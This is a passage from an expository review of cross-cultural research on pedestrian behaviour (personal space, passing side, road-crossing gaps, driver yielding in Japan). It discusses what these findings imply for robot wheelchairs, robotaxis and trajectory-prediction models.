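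Temperature predicted some of the variation. The predicted distance to strangers fell by 0.82 cm for each additional degree in a site's average annual temperature, or about 16 cm for 20 degrees, while the distance to close persons rose by 1.27 cm per degree. Sorokowska and colleagues suggest possible reasons, such as people in cold places huddling with their partners, but did not test them. National wealth, population growth, levels of parasitic disease and favouritism towards one's own group were not significant predictors.

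Women wanted 3.7 cm more distance from strangers than men did. Preferred distance from acquaintances rose by 0.08 cm per year of age, or about 3 cm over 40 years. These effects are small compared with the 61 cm difference between Argentina and Romania, so differences in who took part are unlikely to explain the whole range. Romania's sample contained 48 women and only 8 men, but this imbalance would account for little more than 1 cm of its average. The small size of the sample, 56 people, is a greater concern. The researchers recruited participants through advertisements, in shopping malls and through personal contacts, and no country's sample was random.

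The British Psychological Society notes in its digest of the survey that participants reported what they thought they would prefer, and nobody observed their behaviour. The questions were also about conversation. Someone who wants a stranger to stop a metre away before speaking may not mind the same stranger passing at 40 cm in a corridor, and most of a wheelchair's encounters involve passing people.

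### Bumping into people in the United States and Israel

*Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation* (Xiao, Mead and Mirsky, 2023) compared how people behaved in Israel and the United States by repeating in Israel an experiment first run in the United States. Assistants walked towards oncoming pedestrians in busy places on two university campuses and stepped to the left or right when about 1 metre away. In some encounters they looked in the direction they were about to step, and in others the opposite way. The assistants in each country were locals who shared its habits.

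The researchers recorded 145 encounters in the United States and 100 in Israel. They called it a "full" conflict if the two people gently bumped into each other, and a "partial" one if they brushed against each other or had to swerve abruptly. The published percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of full conflicts:

| What the assistant did | United States | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Looked the way they stepped | 0 of 60 | 12 of 52 |
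| Looked the other way | 3 of 85 | 26 of 48 |
| Stepped left | 1 of 72 | 17 of 48 |
| Stepped right | 2 of 73 | 21 of 52 |

The upper two rows and the lower two rows sort the same encounters differently, but both total 3 full conflicts (bumps) in the United States and 38 in Israel. The partial conflicts in Israel total about 13 when sorted by gaze but about 45 when sorted by side, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. Only the full conflicts are a safe basis for comparing the countries.

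A difference between 2% and 38% is far too large to be due to chance. Xiao, Mead and Mirsky take it to mean that Israelis are less averse to contact with strangers. But the American encounters took place in a hallway and the Israeli ones on an enclosed pavement, and the two may have differed in width and crowding. The assistants also differed, and their timing was critical. Two people walking towards each other at 1.3 metres per second each close a 1-metre gap in about 0.4 seconds, so an assistant who habitually stepped aside a fraction of a second late would have caused many more bumps. Swapping the teams of assistants between countries would help separate their habits from the pedestrians'.

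In Israel, misleading eye movements raised the share of encounters that ended in a bump from 23% to 54%. In the United States, they raised the share that ended in any kind of conflict from 25% to 48%. Pedestrians in both countries evidently used the other person's gaze to work out where that person would go. Clear turn signals may therefore help robots in both countries, whatever the local attitude to contact.

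The study also reports that Americans habitually pass on the right and Israelis do not. In the United States, 46% of encounters led to some conflict when the assistant stepped left, and 31% when the assistant stepped right. In Israel, bumps were about equally common on both sides. Xiao, Mead and Mirsky call the American difference significant, but if partial and full conflicts are counted together, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. The Israeli result is weak evidence that no habit exists among Israelis. Even if they had the same preference as Americans, an experiment with only about 50 encounters on each side would detect it roughly three times in ten.

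### Which side people pass on

Laboratory experiments have measured side preferences more closely. In *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, 40 young adults walked along a corridor 1.75 metres wide at a hospital in Bordeaux. They slightly preferred the right when walking round someone standing still, and preferred it much more strongly when both people were walking. Each person adjusts to the other's first small movement, which amplifies the initial preference.

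The simulation that the Bordeaux team fitted to this behaviour represents the custom with a small constant that turns each walker slightly to the right. Engineers could adapt the simulation to Japan, where people turn to the left, by making the constant negative, provided that people in both countries otherwise avoid each other in the same way.

The amplification may also explain a weak result from Japan. In *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019), people walked round a box in a corridor, and between 53% and 63% of them went left, depending on the box. The higher figure was 20 people out of 32, and if people had no preference, a majority at least that large on either side would occur about one time in five. The box also didn't move, so any preference may not have been amplified as it is when two people meet. Engineers who want to learn a town's passing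 side should therefore watch two people meet, since watching people walk round a parked robot could make the custom look weaker than it is.

Handedness is a rival explanation for side preferences. *Lane formation in an active particle model with chirality for pedestrian traffic* (2022) cites a comparison of pedestrians in the United States and Britain in which handedness affected the side they chose. But in *Go left or right?*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2019) had people start around the edge of a circle and cross to the opposite point, so that everybody met in the middle. About 70% preferred the right, and handedness, sex and height made no significant difference.

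Even if handedness influences individuals, it cannot explain why majorities in different countries choose opposite sides. About 10 to 12% of people worldwide are left-handed, so right-handers are the majority in both France and Japan, and handedness would lead most people in both countries to choose the same side.

*ACME*, a July 2026 preprint by Marpally, Wang and colleagues, is based on much larger-scale recordings of pedestrians. Teams drove or led robots among people at eight sites in the United States, Germany, Spain, Japan and Singapore. Overhead cameras also recorded pedestrians for 43.5 hours at every site except the Spanish one, so the comparisons of how people walk cover only four countries. Software tracked the pedestrians and people corrected its mistakes, producing about 72,000 paths. Nearly three quarters came from two sites, the National University of Singapore and Miraikan,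 a science museum in Tokyo. Every site except Miraikan was a university campus.

To study passing, the researchers took every pair of moving pedestrians who came within 4 metres of each other and noted the direction of one from the other when they were closest. People mostly passed on the right in Germany and the United States. In Japan and Singapore they tended to pass on the left, though less strongly in narrow corridors than in wide corridors and open areas. Marpally and colleagues conclude that people tend to pass on the side they drive on.

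This conclusion fits all four countries, but it is a poor general rule. London's right-hand pedestrian lanes are one exception, and *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* includes reports from 2010 or earlier that people in Korea walked on the left, although South Koreans drive on the right. With only four countries, the match between walking and driving could also be luck, since choosing each country's walking side by coin toss would produce it one time in sixteen.

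The weaker preference in narrow corridors in Japan and Singapore may be due more to crowding than to culture. The sites there were busy, and people often followed closely behind one another. The measurements included people who were following or overtaking as well as people who met head-on, so busy corridors produced many pairs in which one person was directly in front of the other. These pairs don't show which side people pass on. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, the only American site with enough data from narrow corridors, was less crowded, and people there still kept right.

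### Speed and spacing in a queue

Crowding is easier to control when people walk in single file. In *Comparison of Pedestrian Fundamental Diagram Across Cultures*, Chattaraj, Seyfried and Chakroborty (2009) had people in India walk round a closed loop 17.3 metres long, and compared them with people who had walked round an identical loop in Germany. The researchers gave both groups the same instructions, including not to overtake, and varied the number of walkers from 1 to 34 so that they could compare the groups at the same level of crowding.

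People who walked alone averaged 1.27 metres per second in India and 1.24 in Germany. The difference was not significant, and the margin of error leaves room for a gap of only about a tenth of a metre per second. Differences emerged when the loop filled up. For each country, the researchers fitted a straight line

h = a + bv

where v is a person's speed and h is the distance to the next person. The constant a is the space each person would take up at a standstill, and b is the additional space they need for each metre per second of speed. In India a was 0.22 metres and b was 0.89 seconds. In Germany they were 0.36 metres and 1.04 seconds. Both differences were statistically significant.

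*Properties of pedestrians walking in line* (2011) added a French experiment, with an a of 0.45 metres and a b of 0.75 seconds. Solving the equation for v gives the speed that each line predicts at a given spacing:

| Distance to the next person | India | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | 0.65 m/s | 0.42 m/s | 0.47 m/s |
| 60 cm | 0.43 m/s | 0.23 m/s | 0.20 m/s |

The Indian walkers are fastest at both distances, but the French group is faster than the German group at one distance and slower at the other. Neither of these two groups can simply be called "slow" or "fast", because their order depends on how full the loop is. The French researchers were struck more by how similar the three groups were, and saw signs of "a kind of universality" in how people walk in line.

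A robot in a queue could use these lines to decide how much space to leave. At 0.43 metres per second, a gap of 80 cm would match the German walkers, but the Indian line predicts only about 60 cm. People in Kanpur, where the Indian experiment took place, might take the extra 20 cm as an invitation to step in front of the robot. The figures are less reliable close to a standstill. Even with 34 people in the Indian loop, they were never less than about 38 cm apart, so the 22 cm figure for a standstill is an extrapolation.

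The Indian walkers were all men, while the German group included women. The Indians also walked clockwise outdoors, while the Germans walked anticlockwise. Chattaraj and colleagues ruled out loop length as another possible cause, since doubling it in India made no significant difference. Speed varied more among the Indian walkers. With 15 people on the loop, individual speeds ranged from 0.63 to 1.11 metres per second in India and from 0.81 to 0.96 in Germany. A planner that predicted everyone's speed from the national average would therefore make larger errors for the Indian group, even if that average were correct.

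A later comparison of Chinese and Ghanaian walkers adds little. In *Experimental examination of the alleged influence of cultural differences*, Bilintoh and Zhang (2022) report that in groups of 20, the Chinese walked at 0.65 to 0.69 metres per second and the Ghanaians at 0.51 to 0.62. The groups had different mixes of ages, and Bilintoh and Zhang did not account for weather or motivation. Their tables also list average speeds of more than 20 kilometres per hour for people who were supposed to be walking normally, so the calculations contain an error.

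In ACME, people walked faster at the University of Bonn and in Singapore than at the two Japanese sites. But every Bonn location was outdoors, as were many in Singapore, and visitors to Miraikan, the Tokyo museum, slowed down to look at exhibits. Speeds at any one site were similar in open areas and corridors, so Marpally and colleagues conclude that culture and the general character of a location affect speed more than layout does. Their data cannot separate culture from location, because no country in the sample has both a museum and a comparable outdoor campus. Comparing Bonn with Miraikan means comparing students between lectures with families on a day out as much as Germans with Japanese.

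ACME's measurements of distance are also hard to interpret as cultural. In open areas, people left similar amounts of space in front of them at all the sites, slightly less in Germany and slightly more in the United States. In corridors they left less space at their sides, and Marpally and colleagues warn against attributing differences in side space to culture, because corridors with the same label could have different widths. The average distance in front was close to 2.5 metres in American and Singaporean corridors. The researchers call this personal space, but the average includes people who happened to pass within 4 metres, so it does not measure how close they could have come before anyone felt uncomfortable.

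### Predicting people in a new place

Many planners predict where pedestrians will go and choose a path around them. If people walk differently in different places, a model trained on data from one place should make worse predictions in another. Marpally and colleagues tested this with five prediction models trained on ETH and UCY, two small collections of mostly outdoor recordings from the 2000s. Each model used 3.2 seconds of a person's path to predict the next 4.8 seconds.

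The newest model, MoFlow, had an average error of 0.21 metres on the old recordings and 0.31 metres on ACME. Many people in ACME were standing still, which makes them easy to predict. For those who were moving, the average error was 0.54 metres, and the error at the end of the 4.8 seconds was 1.06 metres, enough to put a pedestrian on the wrong side of a corridor. AgentFormer, a model from 2021, did just as well on the moving pedestrians, so four years of progress on the old recordings had not improved predictions for them.

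These errors may have little to do with culture. The new sites differed from the old ones in crowding, buildings and camera positions as well as country, and the published results combine all the sites. The scoring also hides the mistakes that a local custom would be most likely to cause, because each model made 20 predictions for each person and only the best one counted. A model that predicted "passes on the right" 19 times and "passes on the left" once could still get an excellent score in Tokyo, but a wheelchair that acted on the most frequent prediction would meet people head-on.

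ACME's recordings could support a better test. Three American campuses and the one in Singapore all have wide, busy corridors. Researchers could train a model on two of the American sites, score only its most likely prediction, and compare its errors at the third with its errors in Singapore. If it predicted the wrong passing side far more often in Singapore at the same level of crowding, culture would be a much more plausible explanation than it is for the combined result.

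## Crossing the road and giving way in traffic

A pedestrian who crosses a road with no traffic light has to choose a gap between two vehicles. Researchers call this choice gap acceptance and measure the gap by time or distance. A robotaxi has to predict which gap a pedestrian will choose, because someone who accepts a 4-second gap will step out in front of a car that someone else would let pass.

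Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, give a formula from earlier traffic research for the smallest gap a person will accept:

gap = L/S + F

where L is the width of the road, S is the person's walking speed and F is a safety margin in seconds. Suppose a road is 7 metres wide and a woman walks at 1.4 metres per second. She needs 5 seconds to cross, and if she wants 2 seconds to spare, she will accept any gap of 7 seconds or more. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 97 metres in that time, so she will wait if the next car is 80 metres away and go if it is 110 metres away. A man who wants the same margin but walks at 1 metre per second needs 9 seconds, or 125 metres, and will wait in both cases.

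If people in one country are more cautious than people in another, F will be larger there. If they are older and slower but no more cautious, their walking speed, S, will be lower. Either difference makes people wait for larger gaps, so a comparison of gaps has to account for walking speed.

### Germans and Japanese on a virtual street

For *Cross-Cultural Behavior Analysis of Street-Crossing Pedestrians in Japan and Germany* (2023), Sprenger, Hell and colleagues ran the same virtual-reality experiment in Saarbrücken and Tokyo, with 60 people in each city. Participants wore wireless headsets and walked across a two-lane street 4.8 metres wide. Cars passed at 30 kilometres per hour with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds between them. Each person had 60 trials: 15 alone, 15 with a zebra crossing about 6 metres away, and 30 beside virtual pedestrians.

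The last column of this table, calculated from the published results, shows the share of random German–Japanese pairs in which the Japanese participant would have the higher value. A share of 50% would mean no difference.

| | Germany | Japan | Japanese value higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accepted gap | 5.94 s | 6.11 s | 61% |
| Average speed while crossing | 1.43 m/s | 1.51 m/s | 62% |
| Median wait for a gap | 10.23 s | 14.09 s | 77% |
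| Average wait at the zebra crossing | 2.95 s | 4.55 s | 84% |

The difference in accepted gaps is statistically significant but only 0.17 seconds, or about 0.4 of a standard deviation. The Japanese participants also walked faster, so their safety margin under the formula is about 2.9 seconds, compared with 2.6 for the Germans. Measured this way, their extra caution was about twice the difference in accepted gaps, but still only a third of a second.

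Waiting times differed much more. A robotaxi that drove on whenever a pedestrian had stood at a zebra crossing for 3 seconds would leave about half of the German participants still waiting to cross, compared with about 93% of the Japanese. Sprenger and colleagues recommend that cars in Japan show earlier that they will yield, for example by slowing down sooner.

The researchers expected the Japanese participants to use the zebra crossing more often than the Germans, but found no significant difference on average. Individual Japanese participants were more consistent, however. Sixteen always used the crossing and 12 never did, compared with 7 and 7 of the Germans. Sprenger and colleagues also sorted 1,718 paths by shape. On curved paths, people veered towards the crossing or cut its corners. On others, they either used it properly or ignored it and walked straight across, even when waiting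 for a gap took longer than the detour would have. These all-or-nothing paths made up 46% of the Japanese total and 18% of the German one. Curved paths were more common in both countries, so knowing the country would not change an engineer's best single guess.

The German participants came from a university and were 25 years old on average. A recruitment company found the Japanese participants, who were 36 on average, in the general population of the Tokyo region. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the recordings using only people in the same age range and got similar results. This makes age a less likely explanation, but students may still cross the road differently from other people.

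The two teams disagree about the influence of companions, who were virtual pedestrians crossing in either a risky gap of 4 seconds or a safe one of 6.5 seconds. Sprenger and colleagues found that safe companions led people to accept larger gaps, that risky ones had no significant effect, and that the countries did not differ. Zhang and colleagues report that risky companions lowered the German median gap from 6.5 to 5.5 seconds and left the Japanese median unchanged. But their test treats every crossing as an independent observation, although each person contributed dozens, which makes the effect look more certain than it is.

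### Spaniards and Australians in front of a braking car

In the German–Japanese experiment, cars stopped only at the zebra crossing. Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions*, tested how people respond when they are unsure whether a driverless car will stop. They recruited 15 people in Alcalá de Henares, near Madrid, and 15 in Sydney. The virtual car approached a crossing in one of three ways:

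- at 18 kilometres per hour, braking gently to a stop;
- at 30 kilometres per hour, braking hard to a stop;
- at 30 kilometres per hour, braking too gently to stop before the crossing.

Four virtual pedestrians waited for the car to stop, stepped out while it was braking, or stepped out before it began to brake. The researchers combined each type of braking with each type of companion and measured how far away the car was when the participant entered its lane.

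In six of the nine combinations, the Spanish participants stepped out while the car was further away than the Australians did, at the 90% confidence level the researchers chose. Chance alone would produce one or two such differences. Martín Serrano and colleagues do not give a standard effect size, but in four combinations their confidence that the groups differed rounds to 100%. With groups of 15, an ordinary t-test gives that result only if the averages differ by about one standard deviation or more. When the car braked hard and the companions waited, the Australians stepped out slightly earlier, but the difference was not significant.

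A larger gap indicated caution on the German–Japanese street, where the cars kept coming, but boldness here, because the Spanish participants stepped out before they could be sure that the car would stop. An engineer who merged the two datasets under the heading "accepted gap" would mix up cautious and bold pedestrians.

Martín Serrano and colleagues say their findings support the view that pedestrians of Asian origin are more cautious than those of European origin. Nine of the 15 people in Sydney were of Asian origin, but the paper reports no comparison between them and the other six. The difference in caution could equally be between Sydney and Alcalá. It could even come from the headsets, which differed between the two sites and may have affected how people judged distance.

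### What virtual reality leaves out

Virtual reality lets researchers show people in two countries the same street, with the same cars and gaps between them, and measure every step without putting anybody at risk. On real streets, they would have to account for differences in traffic and road width. But people may behave differently when they are in no danger. In the German–Japanese experiment, a collision only stopped the trial and displayed a message. The participants also had no appointment to get to, and could not make eye contact with a driver and wait for a nod.

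The gaps an experiment offers also limit what it can find. *Pedestrian Behavior in Japan and Germany* (Hell, Sprenger and colleagues, 2021), a review of earlier research, cites an observational study in which pedestrians needed gaps of 16 seconds in Japan and 9 seconds in France. Other studies put the German figure at 5 to 6 seconds. On the virtual street no gap was longer than 8.5 seconds, so nobody could show a preference for 16. Participants could only accept a shorter gap or not cross, and 23 Japanese participants ran out of time at least once, compared with one German. The true difference may therefore be larger than 0.17 seconds, although the observational studies took place on different roads with faster traffic.

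### Crossing against a red light

Sueur, Pelé and colleagues observed real pedestrians at red lights in France and Japan. According to Hell and colleagues' review, Japanese pedestrians started to cross against the light in 1.5% of cases and French pedestrians in 55%. Hell and colleagues do not say what these are percentages of, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of the difference than of its size.

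The presence of other people waiting reduced violations by up to 70% in Japan and by 37% in France. Japanese pedestrians were about half as likely as French ones to be influenced by someone crossing. A later analysis found that the French responded only to people already crossing, while the Japanese also responded to those still waiting. A prediction model built for France could therefore leave out the number of people waiting at the kerb. To use that model in Japan, engineers would have to add this number as an input, because adjusting the model's existing parameters could not make up for its absence.

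Pedestrians in Japan also froze, turned back or sped up in 10% of crossings against the light, compared with 5% in France. A robotaxi in either country should be designed to handle someone who changes speed or turns back after stepping out.

Hell and colleagues found no direct comparison of Japanese and German compliance, so they used the French results for Germany because the two European countries are close together and share traffic norms. Their figures for gaps, 9 seconds in France and 5 to 6 in Germany, make that assumption doubtful. According to the review, the fine for crossing on red is 5 to 10 euros in Germany and about 160 euros in Japan, where pedestrians can also face criminal charges.

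The layout of a crossing can matter as much as the country. In one German study in the review, pedestrians broke the rules 3.1% of the time on the first part of a two-stage crossing and 39% of the time on the second. A model that predicted rule-breaking from nationality alone would miss this difference.

### Which drivers stop

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of drivers' performance in response to potential collision with pedestrians*, filmed crossings between junctions in Beijing and Munich and tracked how cars slowed down and sped up again. They found significant differences between the cities in whether drivers yielded, and conclude that engineers should adapt driverless cars before introducing them in developing countries. An earlier paper from the project, Jiang, Wang and Bengler's *Intercultural analyses of time-to-collision in vehicle-pedestrian conflict* (2015), compared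 how close the encounters came to a crash using time-to-collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.

Two cities are a weak basis for conclusions about two countries. Since 2016, the Japan Automobile Federation (JAF), a motorists' association, has counted how many cars stop for pedestrians at crossings without signals. Its results vary greatly within Japan. According to Honda's *The Safety Japan*, JAF uses the same two undisclosed sites in each of the 47 prefectures every year. Its staff make 50 crossings at each site, and they standardize where they stand and when they try to cross.

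Miyagi Prefectural Police list some of the 2021 results. The last column below shows the average number of cars a pedestrian would meet, up to and including the first that stopped, if each driver decided independently.

| Prefecture | Cars that stopped | Average number of cars |
|---|---|---|
| Nagano | 85.2% | 1.2 |
| Shizuoka | 63.8% | 1.6 |
| Miyagi | 51.4% | 1.9 |
| All Japan | 30.6% | 3.3 |
| Tokyo | 12.1% | 8.3 |
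| Okayama | 10.3% | 9.7 |

Drivers nearly always stop for pedestrians in Nagano but hardly ever do in Okayama, so a researcher who filmed in only one of these places would get a misleading picture of Japanese drivers. The law cannot explain the difference, because it is the same everywhere in Japan. According to Niigata's lifelong-learning centre (新潟県立生涯学習推進センター, 2024), drivers must stop for anyone crossing or about to cross, and the penalty for failing to stop in an ordinary car is 9,000 yen and two points.

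The rates have also changed quickly. In Tochigi prefecture, 0.9% of cars stopped in 2018, the lowest rate in Japan. The rate reached 74.8% in 2023 and was 67.8% in 2025, according to *2026 ずっと止まれる栃木県 啓発キャンペーン* (2026) by the newspaper Shimotsuke Shimbun (下野新聞). The newspaper, which runs a campaign to make drivers stop, credits a joint effort by residents. The campaign may well have helped, but drivers elsewhere changed too. The national rate was 17.1% in 2019, according to Honda's magazine, and 53.0% in 2024, according to the Niigata centre. A model trained on Tochigi's drivers in 2018 would have been badly wrong about drivers in the same prefecture five years later.

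JAF's figure for each prefecture comes from two crossings, which may not represent the whole prefecture. SoraNews24's *Only 30 percent of Japanese drivers stop for pedestrians at crosswalks* (2021) reports that JAF observed 8,281 vehicles that year, or about 176 per prefecture. With a sample of that size, random variation would move a rate near 50% by about 7 percentage points either way. That is far too little to explain the difference between Nagano and Okayama, but a change at a single crossing could move a prefecture many places up or down the table.

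Stopping rates can also depend on how researchers measure them. In August 2023, Miyagi's police had observers watch ordinary pedestrians at 11 sites on straight roads. Of 550 cars, 496 (90.2%) stopped, and a second count in November gave 88.9%. JAF, which sends its own staff to cross, had recorded 51.4% in 2021. Drivers may have improved since then, but ordinary pedestrians can also wait for a driver who looks ready to stop, while JAF's staff follow a fixed procedure. An engineer should therefore find out how researchers measured a stopping rate before using it in a planner.

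These counts suggest another reason the Japanese participants waited so long at the virtual zebra crossing. The virtual cars always stopped for someone near the crossing, but most real cars in Tokyo did not. People who had learned to distrust drivers would reasonably wait until a car had clearly stopped. What looks like a cautious national temperament may therefore partly be a response to local traffic.

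A robotaxi should obey the law and stop even where most drivers don't, but it should also allow for what other people expect. Pedestrians in places like Okayama may not step out until it has stopped, and the driver behind may not expect it to brake. In an Ibaraki Prefecture survey of 1,000 people in fiscal 2025, 21.6% gave the danger of being hit from behind or overtaken as a reason for not stopping.

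### Hands, eyes and displays

The most common reason in the Ibaraki survey, given by 34.3%, was that drivers could not tell whether the pedestrian was going to cross. Pedestrians can make their intention clearer. *市街地の無信号横断歩道における横断挙動の基礎的分析* (Fukushima 福島健太, 2023) cites Japanese research in which more drivers stopped when pedestrians made eye contact, raised a hand or stood closer to the road. Official Japanese guidance, quoted in Shimotsuke Shimbun's *TEAM STOP TOCHIGI* (2021), tells people to raise a hand to show that they mean to cross.

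Low stopping rates may therefore sustain themselves. If people expect cars to keep going, they stand well back and look at the traffic instead of the driver. Drivers then can't tell that they want to cross, and keep going. A robotaxi that slows down for people standing back from the kerb could help break this pattern, though it would also slow down for some who are only waiting for a friend. It would also have to use the setting to interpret a raised arm at the kerb, which may mean that the person wants to cross or wants a taxi.

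A car without a driver cannot return eye contact or wave anyone across. Engineers have proposed external displays, lights and sounds to replace these signals. *Teaching Cars How to Speak Human* (Wesseling, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, examines how well such signals work in different countries. In an online survey, people in China, Germany and the United States rated seven technologies. Three scored highest for trust and usability in all three countries: displays on the car, signals built into the street, and augmented reality, which adds images to what a person sees. Germans and Americans consistently favoured displays on the car, while Chinese participants were keener than the others on augmented reality and on assistants in wearable devices.

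Wesseling then tested particular messages in virtual reality in China and Germany. Symbols worked best in Germany, while both symbols and human-like displays were suitable in China. In another experiment, people in both countries found symbols based on traffic signs and road markings more intuitive than designs meant to draw on innate tendencies, but the type of design did not affect how long they took to decide. The results are therefore better evidence of what people like and understand than of safer crossings. They also don't show that one sign would work everywhere, because people have to learn traffic signs, which vary between countries.

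The dissertation recommends using the same hardware worldwide and adapting the content to each culture in software. The display would stay off when the car's movement was clear enough, show a symbol when it was ambiguous, and add a sound in an emergency. Volkswagen printed the dissertation, which states that its conclusions are not necessarily the company's. The dissertation's advice to keep branding out of the signals does not obviously serve a carmaker's interests.

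People in all three countries preferred messages written from their own point of view, such as "you can cross", to messages about the car, such as "I am stopping". But telling someone they can cross can be unsafe on a road with several lanes, because a robotaxi can't guarantee that the car in the next lane will stop. In Tokyo in 2021, that car would probably have kept going. "I am stopping" is more reliable because it describes only what the robotaxi's software can control.

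A car can also signal by slowing down, and this signal doesn't depend on language. In the Spanish–Australian experiment, people in both cities stepped out earliest when the car approached slowly and braked gently. But the gentle stop always began from 18 kilometres per hour and the hard stop from 30, so the effects of braking and speed can't be separated.

### Moving a model between Germany and Japan

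Transfer means using a model trained on data from one place in another. Zhang and colleagues tested it with the recordings from the virtual street. They trained models on one country's pedestrians and used them to predict which gap the other country's pedestrians would accept, whether they would use the zebra crossing and what path they would take. The models used only data on the traffic and the pedestrian's behaviour so far, such as walking speed, waiting time and the number of gaps let pass.

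The results below are for neural networks tested on people who were not in the training data. The figures for gaps and paths are average errors, so lower is better. The figures for the zebra crossing are percentages of correct predictions.

| Prediction | People tested | Trained in the same country | Trained in the other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted gap | German | 1.13 s | 1.10 s |
| | Japanese | 1.03 s | 1.07 s |
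| Use of zebra crossing | German | 93.7% | 91.3% |
| | Japanese | 94.5% | 91.7% |
| Path, predicted before stepping out | German | 0.74 m | 0.74 m |
| | Japanese | 0.84 m | 1.21 m |

Models trained in one country predicted gaps in the other about as well as models trained there. The model trained in Japan even did slightly better on Germans than the one trained in Germany, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths of a second are noise. The median accepted gap was 6.5 seconds in both countries, but the German gaps varied more, so Germans were harder to predict whichever model Zhang and colleagues used.

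For the zebra crossing, the models' accuracy fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, so mistakes about Japanese pedestrians rose by about half, from 5.5 to 8.3 in every 100. The type of model mattered even more. A random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, was right for only 83% of Japanese crossings when trained on German data.

Path predictions transferred well between Germany and Japan in only one direction. The neural network trained on German data had an average error of 2 metres for Japanese pedestrians who ignored the zebra crossing and walked straight across the road. This fits the difference in route choice, because a model trained mostly on people who drift towards a crossing will predict that drift even when it doesn't happen, and a car relying on the prediction would monitor the wrong part of the road.

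Most of this problem disappeared when the models also had the cars' positions and speeds, and the person's distance from the zebra crossing, at the moment the person stepped out. Random forests trained on data from the other country then did only about a centimetre worse than those trained on data from the same country. But by then the pedestrian is already in the road, and a car at 30 kilometres per hour travels more than 8 metres in each second that its planner waits for better evidence.

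### Grouping by conduct or by country

To find the best way to use data from both countries, Zhang and colleagues also compared separate models for each country, one joint model, a joint model with a country label, and a joint model that used clusters. Clustering sorts similar cases into groups, as the Moral Machine researchers did with countries. Zhang's team started with each case in its own group and repeatedly merged the most similar groups. They clustered the paths in the training data by shape, and a second model then predicted a new pedestrian's cluster from what had happened before the crossing.

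| Model | Accepted gap (error) | Use of zebra crossing (correct) | Path before stepping out (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1.082 s | 94.1% | 0.79 m |
| Joint | 1.064 s | 95.2% | 0.73 m |
| Joint with country label | 1.076 s | 94.1% | 0.73 m |
| Joint with clusters | 1.055 s | 94.8% | 0.65 m |

The path figures are for random forests with three clusters, and the others are for neural networks. Clustering helped most with paths, where it reduced the joint model's error by about 11%. For gaps, it improved on the joint model by 0.009 seconds, the time a car at 30 kilometres per hour takes to move about 8 centimetres. For the zebra crossing, it did worse than merging the data. The joint models were also trained on about twice as many crossings as the separate ones, which gave them an advantage unrelated to culture.

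The country label did not improve the joint model on any of these three measures, although it helped a neural network predict paths. A person's behaviour was often more informative. The gaps accepted by Germans who had let two gaps pass averaged 6.2 seconds, and those accepted by Germans who had let five pass averaged 5.5. That difference is four times as large as the one between the German and Japanese averages. Germans who walked at 2 metres per second accepted gaps a second shorter than those who walked at 0.75.

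These results favour grouping pedestrians by conduct when a machine can already see them, at least for predicting paths. However, the clusters contain crossings, not people, so the same person could be in one cluster on the way to work and another on the way home. Zhang and colleagues also drew their clusters from the two countries they tested. People in a third country might cross in a way that fits none of the clusters, and a model would still assign their crossings to the nearest one.

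Before a planner has observed a person's behavior, it can still use local data to predict how they will cross. The data must cover an area much smaller than a country, as the contrast between Nagano and Okayama shows, and be recent enough to catch changes like Tochigi's. The planner could start from the local average and revise it as it watches each person. On the virtual street, it would begin with an 18% chance that a German would take an all-or-nothing path and a 46% chance that a Japanese person would. If stopping and facing straight across the road were ten times as common before an all-or-nothing path as before a curved one, seeing a person do this would raise those chances to 68% and 89%. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise them to 96% and 99%.

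## Learning a norm by watching people

If a planner starts from a local average, the simplest way to get that average is to count what people do. The Vulcan wheelchair, whose software dates from 2018, learned where to travel in a corridor this way. Later systems learn from far more data but share several of its problems, which are easier to see in such a simple method.

### Counting where people walk

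Johnson and Kuipers measured how far across a corridor each person walked, from 0 at the wall on the walker's left to 1 at the wall on the right. Their software divides this range into bins of equal width, adds one to a bin each time it observes somebody there, and divides each count by the total to get a probability, p. Here is how that would work with five bins, 100 invented observations and a weight of 10:

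| Position | People counted | p | 10 × (1 − p) | 10 ÷ (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 5 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Left | 10 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 11.1 |
| Middle | 20 | 0.20 | 8.0 | 12.5 |
| Right | 40 | 0.40 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
| Far right | 25 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 13.3 |

Johnson and Kuipers write that the social cost is proportional to the probability of not being in a position (fourth column). Moving right then lowers the cost for a chair in the middle by 2 points. But their printed formula divides the weight by that probability (last column), which would give the most popular position the highest cost and push the chair towards the left wall. Vulcan moved right, so the formula is almost certainly a misprint.

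The number of bins affects how strongly the custom influences the machine's choice of position. If the engineers split each bin into ten, every probability would fall to about a tenth of its value, and the difference in penalty between the best and worst positions would shrink from 3.5 points to 0.35. They would have to raise the weight to compensate, or a slight detour round a litter bin could outweigh the custom.

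Other people in the corridor make counting harder. With five bins and two directions of travel, each person could be in any of ten states, so four people could be arranged in 10,000 ways. The software therefore divides the corridor into a few strips and records whether the nearest person in each is approaching, moving away or absent. Two strips give only nine situations, few enough for a robot to observe each one many times.

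Vulcan also doesn't separate its counts by building, so it can use them in a corridor it has never visited. This saves a lot of observation, but Vulcan would follow Michigan's custom even in a Tokyo hospital. Johnson and Kuipers suggest that a robot that stays in one building could start from the general counts and refine them there.

To test the method, the researchers ran Vulcan around a figure-of-eight route for about 90 minutes with its old planner, which had no preference for either side, and for about 90 minutes with the new one. The people it met did not know about the experiment, and one researcher stayed with the chair to take over if necessary.

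| | Old planner | New planner |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's average position in corridors | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Chair's average position at doorways and other boundaries | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Pedestrians' average position in corridors | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Pedestrians' average position at boundaries | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Passes with the oncoming person on the chair's left | 59.5% of 42 | 88.5% of 61 |
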